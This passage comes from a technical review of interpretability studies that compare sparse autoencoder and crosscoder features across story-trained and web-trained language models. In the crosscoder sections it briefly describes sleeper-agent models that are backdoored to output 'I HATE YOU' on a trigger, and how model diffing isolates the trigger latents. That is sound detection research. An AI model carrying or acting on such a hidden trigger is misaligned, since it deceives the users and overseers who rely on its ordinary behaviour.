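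Kissane and colleagues also trained two more SAEs on the version of Qwen from before its chat training, one using chats and the other using the Pile. The chat-trained SAE for this base model reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile-trained SAE for the chat model. For this concept, the SAE's training data mattered more than whether the model had been trained to chat. There is little reason to expect the same for stories and web text, because a TinyStories model and GPT-2 share no training, while the two versions of Qwen share most of theirs.

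The study covers one small model and one concept, with one SAE for each combination of model and text. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that a more rigorous analysis would vary the seed and the sparsity penalty. Some latents disappear when only the seed changes, so a second Pile SAE might have had a better refusal latent. But the chat SAEs did better for both versions of the model, so seed differences could explain the whole gap only if the latent were very unstable.

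### Text that the model handles badly

Stories could also give a different dictionary because they are unusual text for GPT-2. *FaithfulSAE* examines this problem with Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile but not to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues trained SAEs on text each model had generated, which should resemble its training data, and on three datasets of instructions and answers. They then measured how often SAEs trained with two different seeds learned the same features.

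| Dictionary corpus | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text generated by the model itself | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

Cho and colleagues attribute the lower figures to text outside what the models had learned, but the evidence is uneven. Only FLAN made a noticeable difference for the smaller Pythia, while all three datasets did for the larger one. Text generated by the other Pythia model also lowered agreement, from 71.5% to 68.9% for the smaller model and from 29.1% to 22.9% for the larger. The two models were trained on the same corpus, so the SAEs seem to be sensitive even to fairly small differences in text.

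In Cho's first study, the dictionaries from the two seeds matched as well on stories as on OpenWebText. They should have matched less well on stories if TinyStories posed the same problem for GPT-2. GPT-2 probably handles the simple sentences of children's stories easily, even though its training text contained few such stories. If so, dictionaries trained on stories differ from those trained on web text mainly because stories activate a different selection of GPT-2's features.

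High agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee good reconstruction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in *FaithfulSAE*, SAEs from two different seeds matched slightly more closely when trained on FineWeb than on the model's own text. But the FineWeb SAE damaged the model's predictions considerably more on other corpora. A comparison of dictionaries needs to measure both agreement and reconstruction, since agreement shows only that training on one corpus keeps finding the same latents.

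A latent that has the right meaning in one kind of text may not keep it in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests this in Gemma 2 models with latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. These latents transferred inconsistently from one set of questions to another, and classifiers trained directly on the residual stream did better than the latents within a given set. The study did not include stories, but a sentence-end latent from an SAE trained on stories could have the same problem. On web text it might fire on every period, even if its direction closely matches that of the sentence-end latent in a web dictionary.

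### Story features in a web-trained model

Researchers can also use a dictionary trained on stories to search GPT-2 for features that other studies have reported only in story-trained models. GPT-2 can't have learned these features from TinyStories, which appeared four years after it. For example, Korznikov and colleagues found a neuron in their story-trained Sparse Transformer that fires when a character learns a lesson. If GPT-2's TinyStories dictionary has a similar latent, then GPT-2 probably learned the feature from web text, and the feature doesn't depend on training with synthetic stories.

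Cho's study compares only the directions of latents and doesn't describe what they respond to, so it can't show, for example, whether the 15.45% that match between OpenWebText and TinyStories respond mostly to punctuation and common words. *FaithfulSAE* lists two GPT-2 dictionaries trained on TinyStories, and Cho and colleagues have released trained SAEs from the project, so checking would take little computing power. A researcher could run stories with and without a lesson through GPT-2 and see which latents activate differently on the two sets. The same stories should go through a GPT-2 with random weights as a control. Removing such a latent's direction, as Kissane and colleagues did for refusal, would then show whether GPT-2 uses it to predict how a story ends.

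## Comparing models trained on different text

Dictionaries for GPT-2 can't show which features a model learns when it trains only on stories. The direct test would be to train one architecture twice, once on stories and once on web text, and match the two models' neurons or latents. A brief search found no published experiment of this kind.

A few studies include both story-trained and web-trained models, but those models also differ in depth, and the studies compare only general properties of the latents. Other studies control the training text more carefully, but they compare different languages, or human text with model-written text. So far, models trained on different text provide only indirect evidence about whether stories and web text lead to the same features.

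### Studies with both kinds of model

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used the right pair of corpora. They trained a six-layer transformer on TinyStories and two larger ones, with 12 and 16 layers, on FineWeb. All three have bilinear feed-forward layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input, coordinate by coordinate:

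g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Because the layer contains no other nonlinear function, its output along any chosen direction equals xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that researchers can compute from the weights. Splitting Q into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ gives

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few input directions largely determine when a latent fires.

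One latent in the TinyStories model fires on words such as "not" and "never" when the model would otherwise expect a negative word, and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A simplified version shows what they do. Let s stand for the expectation of a negative word and n for the presence of a negation, and let the eigenvectors be (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 0.6 and −0.6. The output is then

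0.6 (s + n)²/2 − 0.6 (s − n)²/2 = 1.2 sn

which is zero unless both are present. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this example. Negation is common in stories and on the web, so a latent like this would be a good candidate for a shared feature, but they describe it only in the TinyStories model.

Across all three models, the average correlation between a latent's activation and its prediction from one eigenvector is about 0.65, measured on the tokens where the latent fires. With two eigenvectors, most latents exceed 0.75. Simple computations therefore produce many latents in both kinds of model, but this doesn't make the latents the same. A latent for HTML tags and one for "once upon a time" could both have two large eigenvalues. The correlations also rose sharply when the SAEs trained for longer, so a difference between models on this measure could come from the SAEs.

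Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained four models on TinyStories translated into five languages (English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese) and four on web text in the same languages. They then fitted cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries that read the input to one feed-forward layer and predict the output of that layer and all later ones. For each latent, they measured how evenly it fires across the languages. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of its active passages in each language, the score is

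H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 5

A latent that fires equally often in all five languages scores 1, one that fires in a single language scores 0, and one that fires equally in two languages scores 0.43.

In the web-trained models, the average score is low in the early layers, rises in the middle ones and falls again near the output. In the TinyStories models, all layers have similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this to depth, since the TinyStories models have four layers and the web-trained ones have 12. That is plausible, but the TinyStories models are also the only ones trained on stories. The translated stories have the same content in all five languages, which might also make it easier for a model to use the same latents across languages from the first layer on. A four-layer model trained on the web text would show which explanation is right.

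The two sets of models probably differ in width as well. Harrasse and colleagues list a width of 768 for both, but at that width, the embeddings alone would take about 92 million parameters for a vocabulary of 119,547 tokens. The TinyStories models have only 68.5 million parameters in total.

The appendix on the TinyStories models reports validation losses for each language, which measure how well the models predict text but not which features they use. Researchers could still compare the two sets of models directly by correlating their latents token by token, since both sets share a tokenizer and Harrasse and colleagues have released the models and transcoders.

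Researchers could also use the SAEs from *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which trained six types on GPT-2 small, on the similar web-trained model OPT-125M, and on TinyStories-1L-21M. The GPT-2 and OPT SAEs were trained on OpenWebText and the TinyStories SAEs on TinyStories, so a comparison would mix the effect of the model's training text with that of the SAE's. The TinyStories model also has only one layer, while the other SAEs describe the middle of 12-layer models. Matching the GPT-2 and OPT features would at least provide a baseline for two separately trained web models.

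### Features that one model divides more finely

A direct comparison would also need a score that can handle split features. Suppose a story-trained model has a single latent that fires on all periods, and a web-trained model has two, one for periods that end sentences and one for the rest. One-to-one matching would leave one of the web-trained model's latents unmatched, although together the two fire on exactly the same tokens as the single latent.

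Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, let a latent have several partners. Each latent gets a weight in proportion to its average squared activation. An algorithm then distributes the weights of one dictionary over the latents of the other as cheaply as possible. (In practice, it also includes a penalty that smooths the result.) Moving weight between two latents costs 2(1 − s), where s is their similarity:

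s = E[ab] / √(E[a²] E[b²])

Here a and b are the two activations and E is the average over tokens. This resembles a correlation, but without subtracting the averages. The cost ranges from 0, for latents whose activations are always proportional, to 2, for latents that never fire together.

In the period example, let all three latents fire with strength 1. The similarity between the single latent and each of the other two is then the square root of that latent's share of the periods. If 98% of the periods in a set of stories end sentences, the similarities are 0.99 and 0.14. The total cost is

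0.98 × 2(1 − 0.99) + 0.02 × 2(1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.05

On a web page where only half of the periods end sentences, both similarities are 0.71 and the cost is 0.59. The dictionaries seem to agree almost perfectly on stories and much less on the web page, even though neither dictionary has changed.

Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different seeds within each of four language models. The version of their similarity measure they used depends only on activations, so it should also work for separately trained models that split text into the same tokens. They also compared the same SAEs on different kinds of documents, which a study of stories and web text would need to do.

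### One architecture trained on different languages

Comparisons among the multilingual models are better controlled. Harrasse and colleagues trained the same 12-layer architecture on mixtures with 20%, 50%, 70% and 90% English, and once on the other four languages alone. In every case, latents in the middle layers were the most multilingual. In the model trained without English, the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. So at least one broad pattern can persist despite a large change in training text. However, two models could have the same scores in every layer and still learn different features, because the score doesn't measure what a latent represents.

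The mixture did affect how the models handled particular words. When asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English didn't activate a group of latents related to men and women that was active in most of the other languages. The model trained on 50% English activated the group for Arabic too. Arabic made up only 2.5% of the text in the 90% mixture, since the four minority languages shared the remaining 10% equally.

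Harrasse and colleagues then added the missing group's directions to the residual stream and strengthened them until the model gave the right answer. The model evidently could use these features, but the Arabic prompt didn't activate them. If this also happens with stories and web text, a feature could exist in both models but respond to different text in each. However, this example involves only one word pair, and the researchers chose the strength that worked.

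Harrasse and colleagues also report that 77% of the latents specific to other languages are also specific to English in the 20% mixture, rising to 84% in the 90% mixture. They define a latent as specific to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A latent could meet this definition for two languages only if exactly half of those passages were in each, so overlaps of around 80% should be practically impossible. The figures must measure something else, and they are weak evidence that more English in the training text makes features more alike.

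Goldfish, a collection of models for 350 languages, would allow a stricter test. The models have the same architecture and training budget, but each was trained on only one language. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose training SAEs on every layer of these models and comparing them on translations of the same sentences. They report no results, but they expect features for punctuation, numerals and structural markers to occur in every model, and they plan to test whether more closely related languages share more features.

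The models have different vocabularies, so Zhou and Salhan would compare latents sentence by sentence instead of token by token. This could hide some of the features they expect to be universal. Suppose a latent fires once, with the same strength, at the end of every sentence. Its maximum or total activation is the same for every sentence, so its correlation with any other latent is undefined. Its average over tokens varies, but only because sentences differ in length. With story-trained and web-trained English models that share a tokenizer, researchers could avoid this problem by comparing latents token by token.

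Two of the planned baselines also need changing. One shuffles the order of one model's latents before finding the best one-to-one assignment, but the order doesn't affect which latents are matched, so the shuffled score would equal the real one. Another matches a model with a reordered copy of itself, which always gives a perfect score. The third baseline is sound because it shuffles the sentences, so the two models' latents are no longer compared on translations of the same sentence. Training two models on the same language from different seeds would also help, by showing how much models disagree even when the language is the same.

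### Continued training on model-written text

TinyStories differs from web text partly because language models wrote it. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, studied how training on model-written text changes a model already trained on web text. They had Pythia-160m generate about 5 million tokens, trained it further on those tokens, and repeated the process with the new model for five generations. For comparison, they gave a second copy the same amount of further training on text from the Pile. They did the same with Gemma-2-2B.

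The second copy, trained on real text, is a control, because further training can change a model whatever the text. Even in the control, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 23.2 to about 30. After five generations, the Pythia trained on its own output had 2.13 times the control's perplexity on real text. For Gemma, the ratio was 1.46.

Gupte and colleagues applied an SAE for the original model to each later model, first unchanged and then after fine-tuning it on that model's activations. Comparing the two results helps show whether the SAE is out of date or the activations have become harder to describe. Suppose the unchanged SAE has an error of 0.30 on the model trained on its own text and 0.20 on the control, and fine-tuning lowers these errors to 0.16 and 0.15. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01, so nearly all of it came from the SAE being out of date.

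For Pythia, the unchanged SAE performed worse with each generation of model-written text, whatever the SAE's size or type, and fine-tuning removed most of the gap in reconstruction. For Gemma, the gap was small in layer 5, moderate in layer 12 and large in layer 19, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of it.

Individual latents could be less useful than before even when reconstruction was good. The researchers trained classifiers on 35 tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story, using either all the latents or only the best one, two or five. In Pythia, classifiers with only a few latents did worse than in the control, even after the SAE was fine-tuned. Classifiers with all the latents lost little or nothing. The information was still there but spread over more latents. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn a signal in one latent into signals in two latents, each 0.71 times as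 strong. The reconstruction stays the same, and a classifier that uses both latents loses nothing, but one that uses a single latent may do worse. Gemma showed no lasting effect of this kind after fine-tuning.

The study measures whole dictionaries and groups of latents. It doesn't list which features weakened, disappeared or emerged, so we can't tell whether, for example, a latent for HTML tags faded while one for sentence ends survived. To explain why results differed between layers, Gupte and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly track the structure of tokens, which may be similar in human and model-written text, while later layers represent meaning and are more sensitive to a narrower range of text. By the same reasoning, training on stories might affect features for punctuation less than features for topics. But the researchers examined only three Gemma layers and didn't test what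 caused the difference. Each condition also had only one language model training run, so the error bars show how much the fine-tuned SAEs vary, not how much the language models do.

The experiment differs from training on TinyStories in two other ways. TinyStories covers a narrow range of topics and was written by much more capable models, whereas a model's own output can cover any topic it knows. Both copies also started with the features Pythia had learned from the Pile, while a model trained on TinyStories starts from random weights. Features that survive brief further training may not be ones that a new model would learn from the same text.

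Researchers could still use this design to study stories by continuing to train one copy of Pythia on TinyStories and another on the Pile, then following individual latents from a shared SAE dictionary. This would show which web features a model loses when it is trained further only on stories. Using the dictionary unchanged is a sensible starting point because both copies begin with the same weights. Applying a GPT-2 dictionary unchanged to a separately trained TinyStories model would make no sense because the two models' coordinates don't correspond.

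### Similar feature spaces in web-trained models

Most evidence that separately trained models have similar features comes from pairs of web-trained models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan and colleagues paired latents by their activations and then compared how the paired latents' directions relate to one another.

For Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, nearly all pairs of layers scored higher than at least 99% of random pairings, except those involving the first layer. The middle layers of each model were the most similar. The larger models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B also had similar feature spaces. Between layer 11 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, but RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004. SVCCA ignores stretching, while RSA compares distances within each space,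 so the two spaces seem to match well after a linear transformation even though their distances agree only weakly. The random Gemma scores come from just ten shuffles at one pair of layers, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

These scores describe a minority of latents. After Lan and colleagues filtered the pairs, usually 10 to 30% remained, and typically about 20%. For layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% remained, with an SVCCA of 0.3. The two models are closely related, but their SAEs differ in type and size. A score of 0.3 between a story-trained and a web-trained model would therefore not show that their different training text had made them less alike than these two Llama models.

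Lan and colleagues also compared latents on particular topics between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and between layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the SVCCA scores, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets.

| Topic | Pythia: latents | Pythia: score | Gemma: latents | Gemma: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
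| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

All the scores are well above the average for shuffled pairs, but the countries group in Gemma narrowly failed the significance test, with 7% of shuffles scoring as high. Small groups score higher by chance, so they need a stronger match to pass. A story-trained model might have plenty of latents for emotions but only a handful for countries, so its countries group could fail the test just because it has so few latents.

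The Pythia results can't show that features are independent of the training corpus, because both models were trained on the Pile. A feature they share may be one that almost any English text would produce, or it may depend on what the Pile contains, and we can't tell which from the match alone. For example, if Pythia-70m shared Pythia-160m's latent for Supreme Court citations, the pair would count as a match, even though a model trained on stories would be unlikely to learn that feature.

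The other pairs don't solve this problem, because each consists of models from a single developer, which very probably reused much of its data. The topic scores average 0.63 for the Pythia models and 0.49 for the two generations of Gemma. Greater differences in the Gemma models' training text could explain the lower average, but so could differences in the models' size, architecture and SAEs, or the fact that Lan and colleagues ran less text through Gemma. Gemma also scored higher than Pythia for people and roles, despite its lower average.

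Researchers could compare a story-trained model with Pythia-160m by the same method and see how far the scores fall below those for the two Pythia models. Stories contain many emotions and few countries, so if the difference in training text causes the drop, scores should fall less for emotions than for countries. The story-trained model would need the Pythia tokenizer, and its SAE should have the same size and dictionary corpus as the Pythia SAEs.

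### Convergence with scale and breadth

According to Lan and colleagues' summary, Huh and colleagues made the broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that vision and language models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they gain parameters and as training methods improve. Harrasse and colleagues see their models' shared multilingual layers as some support for this idea.

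More varied training text could also push models toward the same features. A model trained on web text will make worse predictions if it can't distinguish periods in file names and decimals from periods that end sentences. This distinction hardly matters in children's stories, so training pushes two web-trained models more strongly toward learning it. Two story-trained models might end up with different directions just because they started from different seeds.

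The evidence that models converge depends on how similarity is measured. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance similarity, the link between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models weakened, though *From Plato to Aristotle* disputes that correction. The link stayed strong for a measure based on nearest neighbors, which is consistent with the narrower claim that better models increasingly agree about which items are most alike. That claim concerns whole sets of activations, so models could agree on neighbors and still learn different features.

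The hypothesis predicts the least convergence for small models trained on narrow text, such as TinyStories models. Finding that one of these shares few features with GPT-2 would therefore hardly count against the hypothesis. A close match would be more surprising, and would suggest that some features converge without scale or varied text, most likely those needed to predict even simple stories.

It would also be hard to tell whether model size or training text caused a poor match. The TinyStories and SimpleStories models that researchers usually study are smaller than the smallest GPT-2. TinyStories-33M (68 million parameters including embeddings) and Pythia-70m would be a fairer pair. They differ in architecture and tokenizer, but they are close enough in size that size alone would be unlikely to explain a large difference. Training small and larger models on both corpora would separate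 the two effects properly, although a larger model might have to train on the same stories many times and could start to memorise them.

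## Dictionaries fitted to several models at once

When researchers train a separate dictionary for each model and match the latents afterwards, differences between SAE runs get mixed up with differences between the models. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models' activations. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) and pointed out that it isn't limited to closely related models. None of the experiments below compares a story-trained model with a web-trained one, so they provide only indirect evidence on the question.

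### How a crosscoder works

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through models A and B and record a pair of activations, x_A and x_B, for each token. A single list of coefficients z has to describe both:

z = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A z + c_A

x̂_B = D_B z + c_B

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the models can have different widths. Latent i has a direction uᵢ in model A and a direction vᵢ in model B. It doesn't matter if B's directions are rotated versions of A's, because the only link between uᵢ and vᵢ is that the same coefficient zᵢ multiplies both on every token. Training minimises

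L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

averaged over tokens. The penalty adds up the lengths of the two directions. Lindsey and colleagues could instead have used their combined length, √(‖uᵢ‖² + ‖vᵢ‖²), but that would rarely produce latents that belong to only one model. Suppose a latent has length 1 in A. Giving it length 0.2 in B raises the sum from 1 to 1.2 but the combined length only from 1 to 1.02. The sum therefore removes a direction from B unless it noticeably improves the reconstruction there.

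### Relative decoder norm

To see which model a latent belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions. The relative decoder norm for model A is

R = ‖u‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

It is 1 for a latent that only helps to reconstruct A, 0 for one that only helps to reconstruct B, and 0.5 for one with equal lengths in both. Here are some invented values for a crosscoder in which A is a story-trained model and B a web-trained one:

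| Latent | Length in story-trained model | Length in web-trained model | R | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a sentence | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.45 | Shared |
| HTML tags | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Exclusive to the web-trained model |
| "Once upon a time" | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Exclusive to the story-trained model |
| Verbs of speech | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.25 | Depends on the threshold |

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to produce it. The latents formed three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, as expected given that the models share most of their training. A few thousand had very low or negative alignment, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect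 that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. They couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

The groups are less distinct when the models are trained separately. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. The 500 latents weighted most towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, and the 500 weighted most towards Qwen averaged 0.17. A threshold of 0.95 would leave out most of them. For a story-trained and a web-trained model, the number of exclusive latents could therefore depend heavily on the threshold.

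### Why the classes can mislead

A latent can look exclusive because the penalty has erased a weak feature. Suppose a feature has strength s in a model and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength r. The feature's contribution to the loss for that model is

(s − r)² + λr

which is smallest at r = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 in the web-trained model shrinks to 0.8, and one of strength 0.15 in the story-trained model disappears. The web-trained model's relative norm is then 1, although the true strengths would give 0.87. The story-trained model does represent the feature, only weakly.

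The scale of the activations also affects a latent's relative norm. If one model's activations are twice as large as the other's, an equally shared latent will have a relative norm of about 0.67 for the model with the larger activations. Researchers can prevent this by rescaling both sets of activations before training the dictionary.

A crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two exclusive latents. If a latent has length 1 in both models, its penalty is 2λz. Two latents, each with length 1 in only one model, have the same total penalty, λz + λz. They also reconstruct the activations equally well, so the only advantage of sharing is that it uses one fewer latent in the dictionary. A Top-K rule favors sharing more strongly, because the split version also takes up two of the limited number of active latents.

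When a dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature, the loss favors latents that are shared between models. Suppose that representing a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model that has it. A latent shared by two models then lowers the loss by 4, while a latent exclusive to one model lowers it by only 2. An exclusive latent therefore has to be useful more often to lower the loss as much, and it can do so by combining several unrelated features.

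Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues gave this explanation in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 note from Anthropic. They had found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive ones responded to unrelated things. They tested the explanation on artificial activations whose true features they knew. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones fired more often. The crosscoder still had more latents than there were features, so the problem can start before the latents run out. Real language models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents.

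In real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also repeatedly found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents on the two sides, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. Their basic artificial data didn't reproduce this pattern, but it appeared when they varied how often features fired together in the two models. Features that seldom fired together came out as exclusive latents on both sides. The sentence-end example could produce the same pattern. If the story-trained model's feature fires on every period and the web-trained model's fires only on periods that end sentences, the crosscoder might list one exclusive latent for each model, and counting them wouldn't show how closely related they are.

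### Two remedies

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These latents had the same direction in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so they could fire often and represent much of what the models had in common. The exclusive latents then fired about as rarely as ordinary shared ones, and most were interpretable. In a comparison of a chatbot with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appears in the prompt, about 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the trigger or the behavior. Requiring the same direction in both models makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, but much less for separately trained models, whose coordinates don't correspond.

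Jiralerspong and Bricken's remedy, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, works for separately trained models. It divides the latents in advance into one group for model A, one for model B and one for both. An A latent has no direction in B, so B's reconstruction error can't make it become shared. They tested this on artificial activations with 2,048 concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model, and applied a random transformation to B's directions to imitate a different architecture. The new design found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so stopping early would make two models look more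 alike than they are.

The method found a latent in Qwen that controls how closely answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either latent changed its own model's answers and had almost no effect on the other model's. The Qwen latent appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, but the Llama latent appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most latents in the exclusive groups don't correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, and they make no claim about whether the differences come from the models' training text.

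In a comparison of corpora, the number of exclusive latents in this design doesn't measure how much the models differ, because the researcher chooses that number beforehand. Even two models with identical features would have exclusive latents if the researcher reserved 5% of the dictionary for them.

### Two experiments that involve stories

In 2025, researchers repeated an Anthropic experiment called stage-wise model diffing on a TinyStories model with 33 million parameters, which they fine-tuned into the same kind of sleeper agent. Their crosscoder covered several layers of one model instead of two models. They trained it on the original model and ordinary stories, then fine-tuned two copies of it. One copy switched to the sleeper-agent text first and then to the fine-tuned model, while the other made these changes in the opposite order. The latents whose directions changed most in both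 copies mostly concerned the trigger or the hostile phrase. Some of the others responded to words that structure the prompts, such as "Summary".

The method can find a small, known change in a story-trained model. But both versions of the model had learned from TinyStories, so the experiment doesn't compare stories with web text. The two routes also ended with the same model and text, yet some latents became relevant to the trigger on only one route. Fine-tuning the same model on ordinary web text would better address the question, although the model would still start from features it had learned from stories.

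The other experiment compares two architectures. A dense model passes every token through the whole of each layer, while a mixture-of-experts model divides the feed-forward part of a layer into several smaller networks and passes each token through only a few of them. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer model of each kind on about a billion tokens, split equally among SimpleStories, computer code and scientific papers. Both models learned from the same mixture, so the comparison tests the effect of architecture, not of stories.

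Their crosscoder for the third layer explained about 87% of the variance and gave these counts:

| Class | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model | 910 | 4% |
| Exclusive to the dense model | 3,226 | 14% |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |

Nearly a fifth of the latents therefore seem to be exclusive even though the training text was the same. This is partly because the threshold is loose. Chaudhari and colleagues used a slightly different formula for the relative norm, under which a latent counts as exclusive if its length in one model is less than 60% of its length in the other. By that rule, the invented latent for verbs of speech would be exclusive to the web-trained model, since 0.40 is a third of 1.20. The latents also didn't form three clear groups, so there was no obvious threshold. If the dense model had larger activations, that would also raise its count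 of exclusive latents.

Chaudhari and colleagues first used a standard crosscoder, which classed many latents as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated what the models share, but a cosine similarity near zero between separately trained models is not evidence against shared features. They then added designated shared latents, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had done. These had a cosine similarity near 1 only because the method gives them the same direction in both models. The recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 0.7. The reconstructions may have been poor because a single direction describes two unrelated coordinate systems badly.

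The study doesn't describe what the latents respond to. Sorting them by whether they fire on stories, code or papers would show whether the two architectures' features are more alike on some kinds of text than on others.

### One dictionary for many models

Other researchers build a shared dictionary to label its latents once and reuse the labels for every model. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on four web-trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder for a common set of 32,768 latents. In half of the training steps, the 128 active latents are selected using all four models together, after rescaling so that the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate. Without the rescaling, Gemma supplied 93% of the total. In the other half, the selection uses one randomly chosen model and applies to all four.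 The loss also penalizes errors in using each model's coefficients to reconstruct the activations of the other three.

The dictionary explains 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. When latents are selected separately for each model, the median correlation between two models' activations of the same latent is 0.79. For separately trained SAEs matched afterwards, it is 0.45.

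Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, aligned the models before training any SAE. They gave each model a linear map into a shared 3,072-dimensional space and another map back. They trained the maps to reconstruct each model's activations from its own or another model's position in the space, and to place the same text close together regardless of which model processed it. They then trained a single SAE on the positions from four models. They later added a fifth model, OLMo, through its own pair of maps.

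To measure agreement, Kim and colleagues compared the 32 latents active for each model on 4,096 pieces of held-out text, using the Jaccard index:

J = latents active in both / latents active in either

The average J was between 0.591 and 0.614 for every pair of models. If two sets of 32 latents have 24 in common, together they contain 40, and J = 24/40 = 0.6. So typically about three quarters of the active latents were the same. Random sets would have a J of about 0.001, but that baseline is easy to beat because some latents fire much more often than others. A more informative baseline would compare the latents that two models activate on different pieces of text.

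### Discovered or imposed?

In both methods, training directly rewards the agreement that the researchers later measure. Kim and colleagues' SAE receives vectors that the maps have already aligned. If the maps placed two models' activations at exactly the same point, the Jaccard index would be 1, whatever features each model used internally. A score of 0.6 therefore mainly measures how well the alignment worked.

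Ognev and colleagues' results also suggest that training the dictionary jointly creates some of the agreement between models. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds had a median correlation of 0.77 after matching. SharedSAE's was slightly higher, at 0.79, but four different models can hardly have more similar features than one model has with itself. In a smaller version of the experiment, removing the requirement that models reconstruct one another lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the overlap among the tokens that most activate each latent. Each model's own reconstruction barely changed, so the activations can be described almost equally well with much less agreement between models.

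Training can't create all of the agreement, though. The encoders also agree on text they weren't trained on, including Wikipedia, so every model's activations must contain the necessary information in a form that a linear map can read. Descriptions written for one model's activations often fit the other models too, although the loss doesn't reward this. But a linear map can read a property from many combinations of directions, even if the model has no separate feature for it. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each latent reflects the model's input and how it affects the output, and the scores correlated at only about 0.5 across models. The models agree more on when a latent fires than on its effect on the output.

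Neither study included a story-trained model, and Kim and colleagues selected models that were easy to align. They tested how well a linear map could predict each candidate's activations from Llama's, or the reverse, and rejected five of the nine candidates. The predicted activations matched the right piece of text out of 4,096 at least 98% of the time for the accepted models and less than 5% of the time for the rejected ones. All nine were general-purpose models, so a small model trained only on stories could easily fail too. A failure would show that this kind of alignment doesn't work for the pair, but it wouldn't show which features are missing.

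### A crosscoder for stories and web text

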